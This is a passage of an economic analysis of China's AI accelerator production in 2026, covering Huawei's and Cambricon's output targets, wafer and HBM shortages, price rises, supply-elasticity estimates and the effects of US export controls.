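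Cambricon's third-quarter revenue, minus net profit and research spending, leaves about 1.6 billion yuan to cover the chips it sold and all other expenses. Its inventory is seven times that. A memory shortage could explain the stockpile, because a company waiting for one scarce part accumulates the others. Cambricon could also be preparing for a big launch, or buying whatever wafers it can get because it doesn't expect to be offered them again. Customers' advance payments fell from 188 million yuan to 141 million over the quarter, which gives little support to the launch explanation.

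The buying has also used up cash. 郑 (2026) reports in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元* that Cambricon's operations consumed 84 million yuan in the third quarter, and that it had 555 million in cash at the end of September. The company's revenue target for 2026 to 2028 is at least 100 billion yuan. Its revenue had reached 9.5 billion by September, so it would have to average 10 billion a quarter through 2028, nearly three times its best quarter so far.

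Some smaller rivals are growing faster. MetaX's third-quarter revenue rose 367% from a year earlier to 1.5 billion yuan, and Moore Threads' rose more than eighteenfold, from a very small base, to 1.55 billion (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Over that year, their combined revenue went from less than a quarter of Cambricon's to 86%. However, Moore Threads also makes graphics cards, and IDC's published figures don't list its accelerators separately.

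Hygon had more revenue than any of these three, at 5.86 billion yuan in the third quarter. But it also sells general-purpose server processors, so its revenue is a poor guide to its accelerator output. Its profit fell by 5.7% from the second quarter while its sales rose by 15.6%.

### Why company targets don't add up

Huawei's target of 1.5 million and Cambricon's target of 500,000 add up to 2 million. The research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei (*China high-end AI accelerator market 2026*, 2026). If both companies hit their targets, that forecast leaves only 123,000 for everyone else, and T-Head alone probably shipped more than that in six months. Either the forecast is too low, it excludes many of the smaller companies' chips, or at least one of the targets is too high.

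Wafer supply is one reason to doubt the targets. The table totals the advanced wafers Huawei and Cambricon would need each month in 2026, using the yields from earlier sections. It assumes that Huawei makes chips for 40 million phones, and that SMIC supplies the 600,000 or so 910C dies that TSMC's stock can't cover. For Cambricon, it assumes dies as large as the 910C's and the reported 20% yield, which gives about 16 good dies per wafer. The higher figures allow for packaging losses on the 950 and for two dies instead of one in each Cambricon chip.

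| Product | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| Huawei's phone chips | 10,000 |
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s | 3,600–4,800 |
| SMIC's dies for the 910C | 3,600 |
| 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s | 1,600–3,200 |
| Total | 18,800–21,600 |

Nikkei's sources put China's total advanced output at under 20,000 wafers a month in February. If they are right, these products would use almost all of it, leaving almost nothing for the other 200,000 chips in Cambricon's target, or for T-Head, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Moore Threads. At the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts, there would be plenty for all of them, but Cambricon's supply problems are another sign that the lower figure is closer. New capacity during the year, or dies from foreign factories, would ease the shortage somewhat.

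The national total also depends on which company gets the wafers. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies is enough for 25 accelerators before packaging, while a wafer of Cambricon's larger dies is enough for at most 16. Moving 1,000 wafers a month from Huawei to Cambricon would therefore add at most 190,000 Cambricon chips a year and remove 300,000 Ascends, if Huawei had the memory to finish them. Without that memory, Huawei could not turn those dies into accelerators, so the move would raise the total.

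Cambricon's sales also depend on how many chips Huawei can supply. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei's trouble packaging two dies together helped cause a persistent shortage, which let Cambricon and others make up the shortfall. Part of Cambricon's earlier growth therefore came from demand that Huawei couldn't meet, and some of that demand could return to Huawei as the 950 becomes easier to get. ByteDance, which places more than half of Cambricon's orders, was among the companies planning to buy the 950PR.

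Chinese HBM is even harder to divide among designers. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets three quarters of CXMT's 2026 HBM output. The remaining quarter would supply about 85,000 accelerators with 96 gigabytes each, for all the other designers combined. Putting that much Chinese HBM in each of 500,000 Cambricon chips would take about 160,000 CXMT wafers, but CXMT started only about 111,000 in time for 2026 output, and those have to supply all Chinese accelerators, including Huawei's.

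On Epoch AI's assumptions, the smaller designers got 2.6 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the foreign stockpile, enough for 520,000 accelerators at four stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield. But they shipped 840,000 in 2025 alone, so the stockpile can't account for all of them. Many of their chips probably have slower memory or little HBM, and some may contain HBM that their makers bought elsewhere. When the stockpile runs out, the companies that still rely on it will face the same shortage as Huawei.

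### The total for China

Estimates of China's accelerator output in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two, and the press adds to the confusion by describing them all as counts of "domestic chips".

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 1.65 million | 0.94–1.3 million in the first half | all Chinese-designed accelerators |
| J.P. Morgan | 1 million | – | domestic AI chips |
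| DIGITIMES | 0.9 million | 2.12 million | high-end Chinese accelerators |
| Deutsche Bank's expert | 4 million | 5 million | the whole market, with Nvidia |
| TrendForce | 2.7 million | 5 million | unclear |

*China's Domestic Chip Shipments To Surge To 5 Million Unites This Year* (Zafar, 2026) takes its headline figure from an expert who spoke at a Deutsche Bank event and put shipments at 4 million in 2025 and 5 million in 2026. The 4 million is IDC's total for all accelerators sold in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 160,000 from the US company AMD. The expert put the domestic share at 40%, or 1.6 million, which matches IDC's count of Chinese cards. A domestic share of 40% to 50% in 2026 would mean 2 to 2.5 million Chinese accelerators.

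J.P. Morgan's figure of 1 million chips for 2025 is close to the 900,000 that DIGITIMES's growth rate implies. Both are well below IDC's 1.65 million, probably because they leave out weaker cards. Zafar doesn't say whether J.P. Morgan's "chips" are dies or units. If they are dies, a million would barely cover Huawei's own plan for the year.

TrendForce's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the other estimates. Zhang cites its forecast of 5 million high-end chips in 2026, up 83%, which implies 2.7 million in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports the same growth rate for chips designed by Chinese companies. Applying that rate to IDC's 1.65 million for 2025 would give about 3 million in 2026. Counting dies, with two in each 910C and one in every other card, gives about 2.3 million for Chinese accelerators in 2025, which is closer to TrendForce's implied figure.

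IDC's half-year count is the best starting point for 2026 because it records completed shipments. The five Chinese companies with published shares shipped about 940,000 units. AMD and the smaller Chinese suppliers shipped another 380,000, or 19% of the market, in unknown proportions. The Chinese total for the half-year was therefore between 0.94 and 1.3 million. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC didn't say which products make up Nvidia's share, but this omission affects the Chinese companies' percentages more than their unit counts.

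If shipments in the second half of 2026 matched those in the first, China would ship 1.9 to 2.6 million accelerators that year. If Huawei also reached 1.5 million, the range would be 2.2 to 3 million. To reach five million Chinese-designed units, China would have to ship about three or four times as many in the second half as in the first.

Huawei's lead is much larger in computing power than in units. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power China produces. With 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, the national total for 2026 would be about 1.1 million, or 950,000 if the 950DTs with Chinese memory arrive too late. Applying the same share to 2025 leaves about 144,000 H100-equivalents for the 840,000 units that other companies shipped, which makes their average accelerator about a sixth as fast as an H100.

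## How does output respond to higher prices?

Chinese accelerators became much more expensive in 2026. The table's prices for complete accelerators come from three people familiar with the matter, quoted in Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (10 September 2026). The last row is the price a Shenzhen broker gave The Information for smuggled memory.

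| Product | Earlier price | Later price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT card | 167,000–208,000 yuan in July (implied) | above 250,000 yuan | 20–50% |
| Ascend 950PR card | about 60,000 yuan in January | above 80,000 yuan | about a third |
| Ascend 910C board | about 90,000 yuan in January | above 110,000 yuan | about 22% |
| Cambricon 690 | unpublished | unpublished | 20–30% in two months |
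| HBM3E stack, unofficial | several hundred dollars | about $4,000 | several-fold in a year |

The 950DT prices are quotes for a card Huawei had not yet launched, and the size of the rise depended on the contract. According to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*, Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had published no news of a price rise, which falls short of denying one.

Reuters' sources blamed memory, which they said costs several times as much on the grey market as it does for buyers outside China. Huawei's prices fit this explanation. Both versions of the Ascend 950 have the same processor dies, yet the 950DT costs about 170,000 yuan ($25,000) more than the 950PR. If a fifth of packages fail, the difference comes to about $140 per gigabyte of HBM used in making a 144-gigabyte 950DT, or $210 for the 96-gigabyte version. The broker's price is $111 to $167 per gigabyte. Buyers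 therefore seem willing to pay at least the street price for HBM inside a finished card.

Higher prices encourage expansion only if they rise faster than costs, and the two versions probably differ in whether they do. If Huawei bought all four stacks for a 950DT at $4,000 each instead of $360, the memory in each finished card would cost about 122,000 yuan more, but the quoted price rose by only 42,000 to 83,000 yuan. Huawei could be earning less on such a card than before, although one with Chinese memory may be more profitable.

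The 950PR's price rose by $3,000, and memory costs can't account for all of that if the card uses ordinary memory, as Epoch AI thinks. CXMT's third-quarter revenue implies a price of at most $17 a gigabyte, so 128 gigabytes would cost at most about $2,150. The rest of the increase must come from other costs, such as SMIC's more expensive wafers, or from a higher margin.

### Computing power per dollar

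Epoch AI compared the 950DT with Nvidia's B300, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000 respectively. At those prices, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar, and the two chips give the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The table updates the comparison with the prices Reuters reported. It also shows a B300 at $46,000, because Ford and King (2026) reported in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* that Nvidia's prices were rising too.

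| Chip and price | 4-bit operations per second per dollar (billions) | Bandwidth per dollar (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| B300 at $40,000 | 338 | 200 |
| B300 at $46,000 | 293 | 174 |
| 950DT at $20,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 950DT at $37,000 | 54 | 107 |
| 950PR at $12,000 | 131 | 134 |

The B300 now gives about six times as much computing power per dollar as the 950DT, or five and a half times if the B300's price has risen by 15%. It also gives nearly twice the bandwidth per dollar. The 950PR gives more of both per dollar than the 950DT, even at the reduced speed at which Huawei sells it. The 950DT's advantage is its higher bandwidth per chip, which matters to customers who want quick answers from a large model.

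Chinese companies can't order a B300 for $40,000, so this comparison is a poor guide to what they will pay. They could more realistically buy an H200 on the mainland market, where sellers were asking more than 750,000 yuan at the end of October, including the chip's share of a server. Two 950DTs have about the same peak speed and together cost 500,000 yuan without a server. Many buyers would pay extra for Nvidia's software, but Huawei could probably raise its price further without losing many customers.

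### Output in the same months

If output responded quickly to price, it should have risen noticeably in the second half of 2026. The sources Popa cites said in October that Chinese designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. Zhang Mingxing, a Tsinghua University computer scientist whose company runs AI models on Chinese chips, said buyers use up nearly everything the chipmakers can produce, according to 金融界's *多家国产AI芯片公司三季报营收高增，章明星称“国产芯片不愁卖”* (2026).

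Cambricon is the best-documented case. Its year-on-year revenue growth slowed from about 160% in the first quarter to 76% in the second, China Economic Review reports, then recovered to 104% in the third. Third-quarter sales still missed expectations as supply tightened. Revenue grew 13.5% from the second quarter to the third, so if the company's average price rose 10%, it would have sold only about 3% more chips.

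Cambricon also has parts that it isn't turning into chips. It wrote down its inventory by 502 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because stockpiled raw materials were ageing, according to *明年芯片出货超100万颗？* (可, 2026). This is consistent with a memory shortage, although some of the parts may be for older designs.

Supply to a single customer can respond much faster than national output. In June, Reuters reported that Iluvatar CoreX would deliver at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026. By September the figure had risen to 100,000, and Iluvatar was giving ByteDance some chips it had meant to use itself. Iluvatar must also have expanded production, because 100,000 is twice the number of chips it shipped to all its customers in 2025, by IDC's count. But it would have had to start most of the extra wafers before prices rose in the summer.

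### Why the simple calculation gives three

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will rise from 800,000 units in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, while the price of a 910C rose from 90,000 to 110,000 yuan. Dividing one rise by the other, in logarithms because the changes are large, gives:

ln(1.5 ÷ 0.8) ÷ ln(110 ÷ 90) = 0.63 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 3.1

Other reasonable choices of output and price give very different answers.

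| Measure of Huawei's output | Change | Price used | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units, 2025 to 2026 | 800,000 to 1.5 million | 910C | 3.1 |
| All units, 2025 to 2026 | 800,000 to 1.5 million | 950PR | 2.2 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 to 2026 | 576,000 to 880,000 | 910C | 2.1 |
| Units shipped, half-year to half-year | about 500,000 to 572,000 | 910C | 0.7 |
| Units with HBM, 2025 to 2026 | 800,000 to 750,000 | 910C | −0.3 |

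The first result mixes different products, because half of the 2026 units are 950PRs, which Huawei didn't sell in 2025, while the price is for a 910C. If the calculation includes only accelerators with HBM, output falls as the price rises.

Huawei also planned much of the growth before prices rose. In 2025 it intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). Its plan for 750,000 950PRs was public by March. The 950DT's price rose between July and September, too late to affect much of 2026 output, because it takes five months to get from memory wafer to accelerator. About 510,000 of the 2026 units depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

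Costs and demand rose at the same time, which creates a further problem. Suppose output grows according to this rule, with every change in per cent:

growth in output = k + e × (p − c)

Here p is the rise in the accelerator's price, c is the rise in costs unrelated to how many accelerators the company makes, k is the output growth that would have happened anyway, and e is the true elasticity. If e is 0.5, p is 20%, c is 10% and k is 60%, output grows by 65%. Dividing that by the price rise gives an estimated elasticity of 3.25, more than six times the true figure. If k is zero instead, output grows by 5% and the estimate is 0.25, half the true figure.

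Much of the rise in memory costs belongs in c. China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026) reports that memory prices rose five- to sevenfold from early 2025 as factories moved production to AI servers. This would have happened whatever Huawei did. The extra premium on smuggled HBM does not belong in c, because Chinese accelerator makers help push it up when they try to expand. The premium is a reason the elasticity is low, so subtracting it would make supply look more elastic than it is.

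### What would identify the true figure?

Measuring how supply responds to price requires an event that raises demand for Chinese accelerators without changing what they cost to make. Possible examples are the American ban on Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Beijing's limits on H200 purchases, and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping in November 2026. If one of these events pushed Chinese accelerator prices 10% above their earlier path, and output a year later was 4% above what the makers had planned, the one-year supply elasticity would be 0.4.

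Economists call such an event an instrument. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to estimate how chip buyers, rather than producers, respond to price. Its instruments are things that change a foundry's costs but not its customers' needs, such as local wages and the foundry's past output. The data are 17,089 quarterly responses from a survey of companies that buy wafers.

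Nobody has published comparable data on Chinese accelerators. Estimating how output responds to price would require at least monthly shipments and actual contract prices for each model, along with stocks of dies and memory to separate new production from the use of old parts. Production plans made before a price rise would help show what output would have been without it. Even with these data, a subsidy or a new factory that began in the same months could distort the estimate.

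### Money now, capacity later

High prices also raise profits, which companies can spend on factories. CXMT's third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, up 613% from a year earlier, according to Zhang in the Global Times. If it kept the 70% operating margin it reached earlier in the year, its operating profit that quarter was about 83 billion yuan, nearly three times the spending set out in its listing prospectus. Machines, engineers and time are therefore more likely than money to limit its expansion.

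CXMT now also has a stronger reason to make HBM. Its third-quarter revenue implies that it earned about $18,700 per wafer, mostly from ordinary memory. The 370 gigabytes from an HBM wafer would be worth $41,000 to $62,000 at the broker's prices. CXMT may not be able to charge that much, but an HBM wafer would bring in as much as an ordinary one at only about $50 a gigabyte. Popa's sources expect its HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign memory.

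Chip designers have gained too. Sinolink Securities, a Chinese broker cited by 金融界, puts the AI chip industry's profits at 9.6 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 154%, while revenue rose 75% to 39.2 billion. The profit margin rose from about 17% to 25%. But these companies mostly own no factories, and if they all spend their profits bidding for the same SMIC wafers, they only raise the price. The money funds new factories only if suppliers use it to expand. Cambricon's advance payments to its suppliers grew from 0.75 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 3.04 billion in September, which could help pay for such expansion.

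Even loss-making companies can raise money by listing shares, as the chip designer Enflame did in 2026, but this funding is unreliable. Chinese AI chip shares fell in late October despite strong earnings, as investors worried about returns on AI spending (Ge 2026, *Chart of the Day*). 中国证券报 put Cambricon's market value at 586 billion yuan on 23 October, down from more than 1 trillion at the end of June.

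State funding is steadier. The Chinese government wants self-sufficiency at almost any cost, so much of the capacity that state funds pay for would exist even if accelerators were cheap. That capacity belongs in k in the formula above.

Zhang Mingxing expects the shortage to ease only in 2028 or 2029, when new production lines open. Micron, the American memory maker, expects memory to stay scarce beyond 2027 because new factories need buildings, skilled workers and energy, 观察者网 reports. A company that approves a factory today must therefore guess the price in 2029. If it expects Nvidia to return to China or the memory shortage to end by then, today's high price gives it little reason to build.

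### Does experience make up for old machines?

Higher prices can increase future output in another way. A factory that makes more chips this year gets more practice, and so may ruin fewer next year. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, studied this with quarterly shipments by 32 makers of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each company's costs from the market price and its market share. On average, costs fell by 20% each time experience doubled, with a range of 10% to 27% across the generations of memory. In symbols:

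cost = initial cost × (experience ÷ initial experience)^−0.32

If all of the saving comes from better yield, a 20% lower cost means 25% more good memory from each wafer. CXMT started about 111,000 HBM wafers in time for 2026 accelerators. If it expands as SemiAnalysis forecasts, the running total will be about 496,000 for 2027 and 1.22 million for 2028. An overall yield of 25% would then rise to about 40% for 2027 and 54% for 2028. Irwin and Klenow measure experience in chips shipped instead of wafers, which would make the improvement somewhat faster. If Morgan Stanley's 40% yield figure for November 2026 covers the whole process, it would put CXMT ahead of this schedule.

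A new generation of memory could undo much of the gain. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases, so CXMT may have to relearn a lot for HBM4. SMIC may carry over more of its experience when it moves from N+3 to N+4. Goldberg and colleagues find that experience with one process also lowers the cost of others at the same foundry, and they estimate a learning rate of about 22% for logic foundries between 2004 and 2019.

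There are still reasons to expect SMIC to learn more slowly. Practice can reduce defects, but a wafer that needs 75 exposures will still need most of them after years of practice. Yield also can't exceed 100%, so if 35% of Ascend 950 dies work today, SMIC can multiply its good dies per wafer by at most 2.9.

SMIC also gets less help from abroad than earlier foundries did. In Irwin and Klenow's data, a firm learned about a third as much from a chip made by another company as from one it made itself, but the rest of the world made so many more chips that the firm learned more from them in total. If other companies' output is four times a firm's own, and each of their chips adds 30% as much experience as one of the firm's, losing access to that experience raises the firm's costs by 29%. Goldberg and colleagues warn that companies can cut countries off from this kind of knowledge. SMIC can also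 learn less about multi-patterning from foreign rivals that print their finest layers with EUV.

It isn't certain that higher volume produces the learning. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with output, the learning rate dropped from 18% to 1% for one chip generation and rose from 19% to 32% for the next. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the gains to deliberate work on yield rather than to volume alone. It also finds that factories lose some of this knowledge when they transfer a new process, which could slow Hua Hong as it adopts SMIC's process. If engineers' time matters more than the number of wafers, a high price speeds up learning only when it pays for more engineers.

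A 20% learning rate is a reasonable assumption for CXMT while it stays with HBM3E. For SMIC's DUV processes, 10% to 20% seems safer.

### Estimates for three horizons

The ranges below are judgments about how much a lasting 20% rise in accelerator prices would change China's output of computing power from what it would otherwise have been.

| Time to respond | Elasticity | Extra output after a 20% price rise |
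|---|---|---|
| A few months | 0 to 0.2 | 0–4% |
| One to three years | 0.4 to 1.2 | 8–24% |
| Beyond three years, with imported machines | 1 to 2.5 | 20–50% |
| Beyond three years, without them | 0.3 to 1 | 6–20% |

The range for output's response over a few months is low because new wafers can't become accelerators in that time, SMIC has little idle capacity, and Huawei has used up most of its foreign parts. CXMT's small response to the soaring price of ordinary memory in early 2026 also supports a low range.

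The range for one to three years comes from the formula that combines the elasticities of the inputs. Suppose memory makes up half the cost of an accelerator and dies a fifth, and the elasticity of dies is 1.4, as it would be if Huawei moved some wafers from phones. If the elasticity of Chinese HBM is 0.25, the elasticity of accelerators is about 0.45. If CXMT responds strongly to the high price of HBM and its elasticity reaches 1, the elasticity of accelerators rises to 1.4. The upper end of the range is slightly lower because officials and long-term contracts determine where some of the memory goes.

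Beyond three years, how much higher prices raise output depends mainly on whether Chinese factories can still import chipmaking machines. If they can, companies can spend their high profits on new production lines. Otherwise, the extra money can pay for more engineers and for Chinese toolmakers to expand, both of which take longer to increase output.

The elasticity would be somewhat higher if measured in units, because Huawei can make more 950PRs with ordinary memory. But price explains only a small part of the growth that forecasters expect. CXMT should start about three and a half times as many HBM wafers in time for 2027 accelerators as for 2026 ones, and it had planned most of that increase before Huawei raised its prices.

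## Do export controls slow domestic supply or speed it up?

Export controls can slow domestic supply or speed it up, depending on what they block. A ban on Nvidia's chips sends more customers to Huawei, while a ban on memory or chipmaking equipment limits how many of them Huawei can serve. So far the limits on memory and equipment have mattered more, because Chinese companies could already sell nearly every accelerator they made.

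### What each control changes

| What the US restricts | Effect on Chinese supply | How soon output changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | More demand for Chinese chips, but no more dies or memory to make them with | One to three years, through investment |
| HBM | Less foreign memory, and more demand for CXMT's | A few months after stocks run out |
| Chipmaking machines | Slower growth at SMIC and CXMT | One to three years, or longer if they have stockpiled |
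| Parts and servicing | Fewer good wafers from machines already in use | Months to a few years |

The HBM ban slows domestic supply by cutting off memory that Huawei needs now, but it also speeds it up by removing CXMT's strongest competitors from the Chinese market. Before the ban of December 2024, the only recognised HBM producers were Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026). Two years later, CXMT is making small quantities of HBM3E.

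Controls on servicing can reduce a factory's existing output, while controls on new machines only limit its growth. Suppose a factory processes 50,000 wafers a month and plans to grow by 20% a year, reaching 86,400 after three years. If it can't buy new machines, it stays at 50,000. If it also loses servicing, and breakdowns disable a tenth of its remaining capacity each year, it falls to about 36,000 over the same period. But if it had bought two years' worth of machines before the ban and could still get them serviced, it would reach 72,000 before its growth stopped.

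### The argument that denial speeds substitution

Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the view that export controls speed up China's domestic supply. At the Computex trade fair in Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the energy and government support to develop faster.

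Export controls could speed up domestic supply by giving Chinese chipmakers more dependable customers. A company that can't buy Nvidia chips has to adapt its software to Huawei's Ascend chips, and once it has paid for that work it has less reason to switch back. Huawei can then count on future orders, which makes it safer for SMIC and CXMT to build production lines. Scarcity also raises prices and profits, and a foreign ban makes it easier for officials to justify subsidies.

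Chinese analysts quoted by Zhang in November 2026 said that customers were turning to Chinese chips because of geopolitical uncertainty, and that developers were working on software layers to make those chips compatible. CXMT told investors that it had signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers, although it mostly sells ordinary memory.

Software may be the strongest part of the argument, because improving it needs no extra wafers. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese AI companies run more of their work on Ascend, find its weaknesses and help Huawei fix them. Huawei would also learn earlier what the next models will need. Epoch AI also says Chinese companies may share more about their models with Huawei than secretive Western laboratories would with a supplier. Better software would increase the useful work each accelerator does, but not the number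 of accelerators.

ASML makes a similar argument about chipmaking machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that further US restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Huang and Dassen both have a commercial interest in selling to China, so their forecasts need support from other evidence.

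An investor also has to believe that the protection will last. Suppose a production line costs 10 billion yuan and earns 4 billion a year while Nvidia stays out of China, and nothing afterwards. If the owner expects Nvidia to stay out for four years, expected earnings are 16 billion. If there is an even chance that Nvidia returns after one year rather than four, they fall to 10 billion, which only covers the cost.

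US policy has not offered that certainty. Washington banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later. According to Patel and colleagues, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the US had to resume Nvidia's sales to get China to restart rare earth shipments. A Chinese investor could reasonably have concluded that the next ban might also end in a trade deal.

### Would more demand produce more chips?

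Epoch AI and Patel et al. think the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not demand, limits China's output of AI chips, so extra orders mostly raise prices or lengthen the wait.

Chinese demand for AI chips far exceeded domestic supply well before Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026. Zhang cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that China accounted for 20% to 30% of world demand in the first half of the year but only 6% of supply. If both figures measure value, Chinese companies made enough chips to meet only 20% to 30% of domestic demand.

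Shipments in that half-year support Huang less than they first seem to. By IDC's count, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer accelerators in China than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped about 270,000 more. Huawei gained customers that Nvidia lost, but it served many of them from a stockpile, and most of the units it shipped were probably older Ascends with foreign HBM.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made 1.175 million units in 2025, compared with the 805,000 they expected, and more than five million in 2026. They concluded that Huawei's expansion would have gone ahead in full without the controls.

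The estimate for 2026 is probably too high, because it assumes that SMIC has plenty of advanced wafers. If China makes about 20,000 advanced wafers a month and phones use half, the rest would provide dies for about 2.4 million finished Ascend 950s a year, with none left for Cambricon. That is still 1.6 times the 1.5 million units that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the lack of HBM has held back production even if wafers are this limited.

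We can roughly compare the two effects. If keeping Nvidia out raises the price of Chinese accelerators by 20%, output would rise by 8% to 24% within one to three years at the elasticities estimated earlier. About 43% of Huawei's computing output in 2026 depends on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. If Huawei lost all of that memory and its remaining output then grew by 24%, its total output would still be 29% lower than before.

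This comparison leaves out what CXMT gains from the HBM ban. If Huawei could still buy from Samsung, CXMT would have less reason to make HBM while ordinary memory is so profitable. The ban could therefore raise Chinese HBM output over five years or more. But over the next two or three years, CXMT's extra output is unlikely to make up for the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix could have supplied.

### Beijing also keeps Nvidia out

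Huang's argument depends on Chinese companies buying many more Nvidia chips if Washington allows it. They probably would, but their government has repeatedly discouraged them from buying. In July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In September the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip designed to meet the US limits.

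Beijing did much the same with the H200 in 2026, leaving most of the chips in Hong Kong. Huawei therefore had a protected market even though American rules allowed the sales.

Beijing's control over imports weakens the claim that selling more Nvidia chips would slow China's own production. If Washington allows a million chips and Beijing admits 100,000, Huawei loses at most 100,000 sales, and perhaps none if it has already sold everything it can make. Beijing can also admit more chips during a shortage and fewer when Huawei has spare stock, which protects Chinese suppliers while leaving Chinese AI companies with more chips than a total ban would.

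But Beijing can't fully protect Huawei from Nvidia by itself. Chinese companies want Nvidia chips badly enough to smuggle them or rent them abroad, and officials who worry about falling behind in AI may let more in. Even if they did, an American ban would limit how many chips Chinese companies could buy. The ban therefore gives Huawei some extra protection, though less than it would if China's market were otherwise completely open.

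### Investment before and after the controls

China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began well before the controls of October 2022. The government published a national plan for the chip industry in 2014 and set up a state investment fund, known as the Big Fund, to pay for it. Made in China 2025, a wider industrial plan, followed in 2015. CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei announced the first Ascend chips in 2018, when it could still use TSMC.

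The first Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second about 204 billion in 2019 and the third 344 billion in 2024. The second was 47% larger than the first. The same percentage increase would have brought the third to about 300 billion, so the controls might explain the other 44 billion. Two earlier funds are too few to establish a trend, and Washington had already restricted Huawei before the second fund began. Still, the figures suggest that much of the state's spending would have happened anyway.

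Patel and colleagues see Chinese policy the same way. They think Beijing wants to control every layer of AI, from silicon up, and they compare this policy with China's exclusion of Google in the 2010s, which helped Chinese internet companies grow.

Huawei's investment is better evidence that export controls can speed up domestic supply. Until 2020, Huawei designed chips and paid TSMC to make them. After the controls cut off its access to TSMC, it became one of the world's largest buyers of chipmaking equipment. Huawei probably would not have spent so much on factories if TSMC had still been available.

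But Huawei could respond this way only because it could still buy machines. Patel and colleagues say Huawei bought more than $9 billion of tools, to use in its factories and to copy. Losing an input leads a company to invest in making it, and the investment succeeds much sooner if the company can still buy the equipment it needs. A ban on accelerators alone therefore encourages Chinese production more than a ban that also covers memory, machines and parts.

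China may now be replacing some of the machines too. A July 2026 report said that a Chinese company had begun producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer lines by shining light through a layer of water. American chip shares fell on the news, according to China Daily's *US chip stocks slide on report of China's homegrown DUV lithography breakthrough* (2026). Three months earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* noted that nobody had confirmed that a factory was using the comparable machine from the Chinese toolmaker SMEE in production. A few working machines would be an important technical step, but to replace ASML's, SMIC would need many that could run reliably all day.

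### What Beijing asked for

In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM. Patel and colleagues consider it significant that they did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. If Beijing had thought the HBM controls were helping China by protecting CXMT, it would have had little reason to ask for them to be relaxed.

The request also fits Beijing's treatment of Nvidia, whose accelerators can take sales from Huawei. Imported memory stacks let Huawei build accelerators to sell. Chinese officials appear to want foreign inputs without foreign competition, which would speed up domestic output more than either open trade or a complete ban.

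Chinese officials may have left lithography out of their request because relief would require Dutch agreement, which they didn't expect to get. They may also have considered it less urgent because Chinese companies could still buy many of the machines they needed. The request is good evidence that HBM was the most urgent shortage in 2025, but weaker evidence of which controls will matter in 2030.

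### Notice, and gaps between allies

Export controls lose much of their effect when buyers can anticipate them. Samsung rushed seven million HBM stacks to China before the compliance deadline, enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield. Without those shipments, China would have had six million stacks, fewer than the roughly 7.3 million that Huawei's 2025 output required.

The threat of export controls can lead companies to stockpile even if the controls are never imposed. CXMT bought years' worth of chipmaking machines in 2024 because it expected the US to add it to the Entity List, which would have required suppliers to get special licences to sell to it. The US did not add it, so CXMT had its stockpile and could still buy more.

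The rules also differ from country to country. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its equipment controls. While it waits for their governments to adopt similar rules, Japanese suppliers can charge extra for rush orders. Even when Japan and the Netherlands match a rule, they don't match the American limits on re-exports, according to Patel and colleagues, so a restricted machine can reach China through another country.

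South Korea matters most for memory. Samsung's rush of shipments was legal until the American deadline, and Patel and colleagues consider Korean cooperation essential to stopping later diversion.

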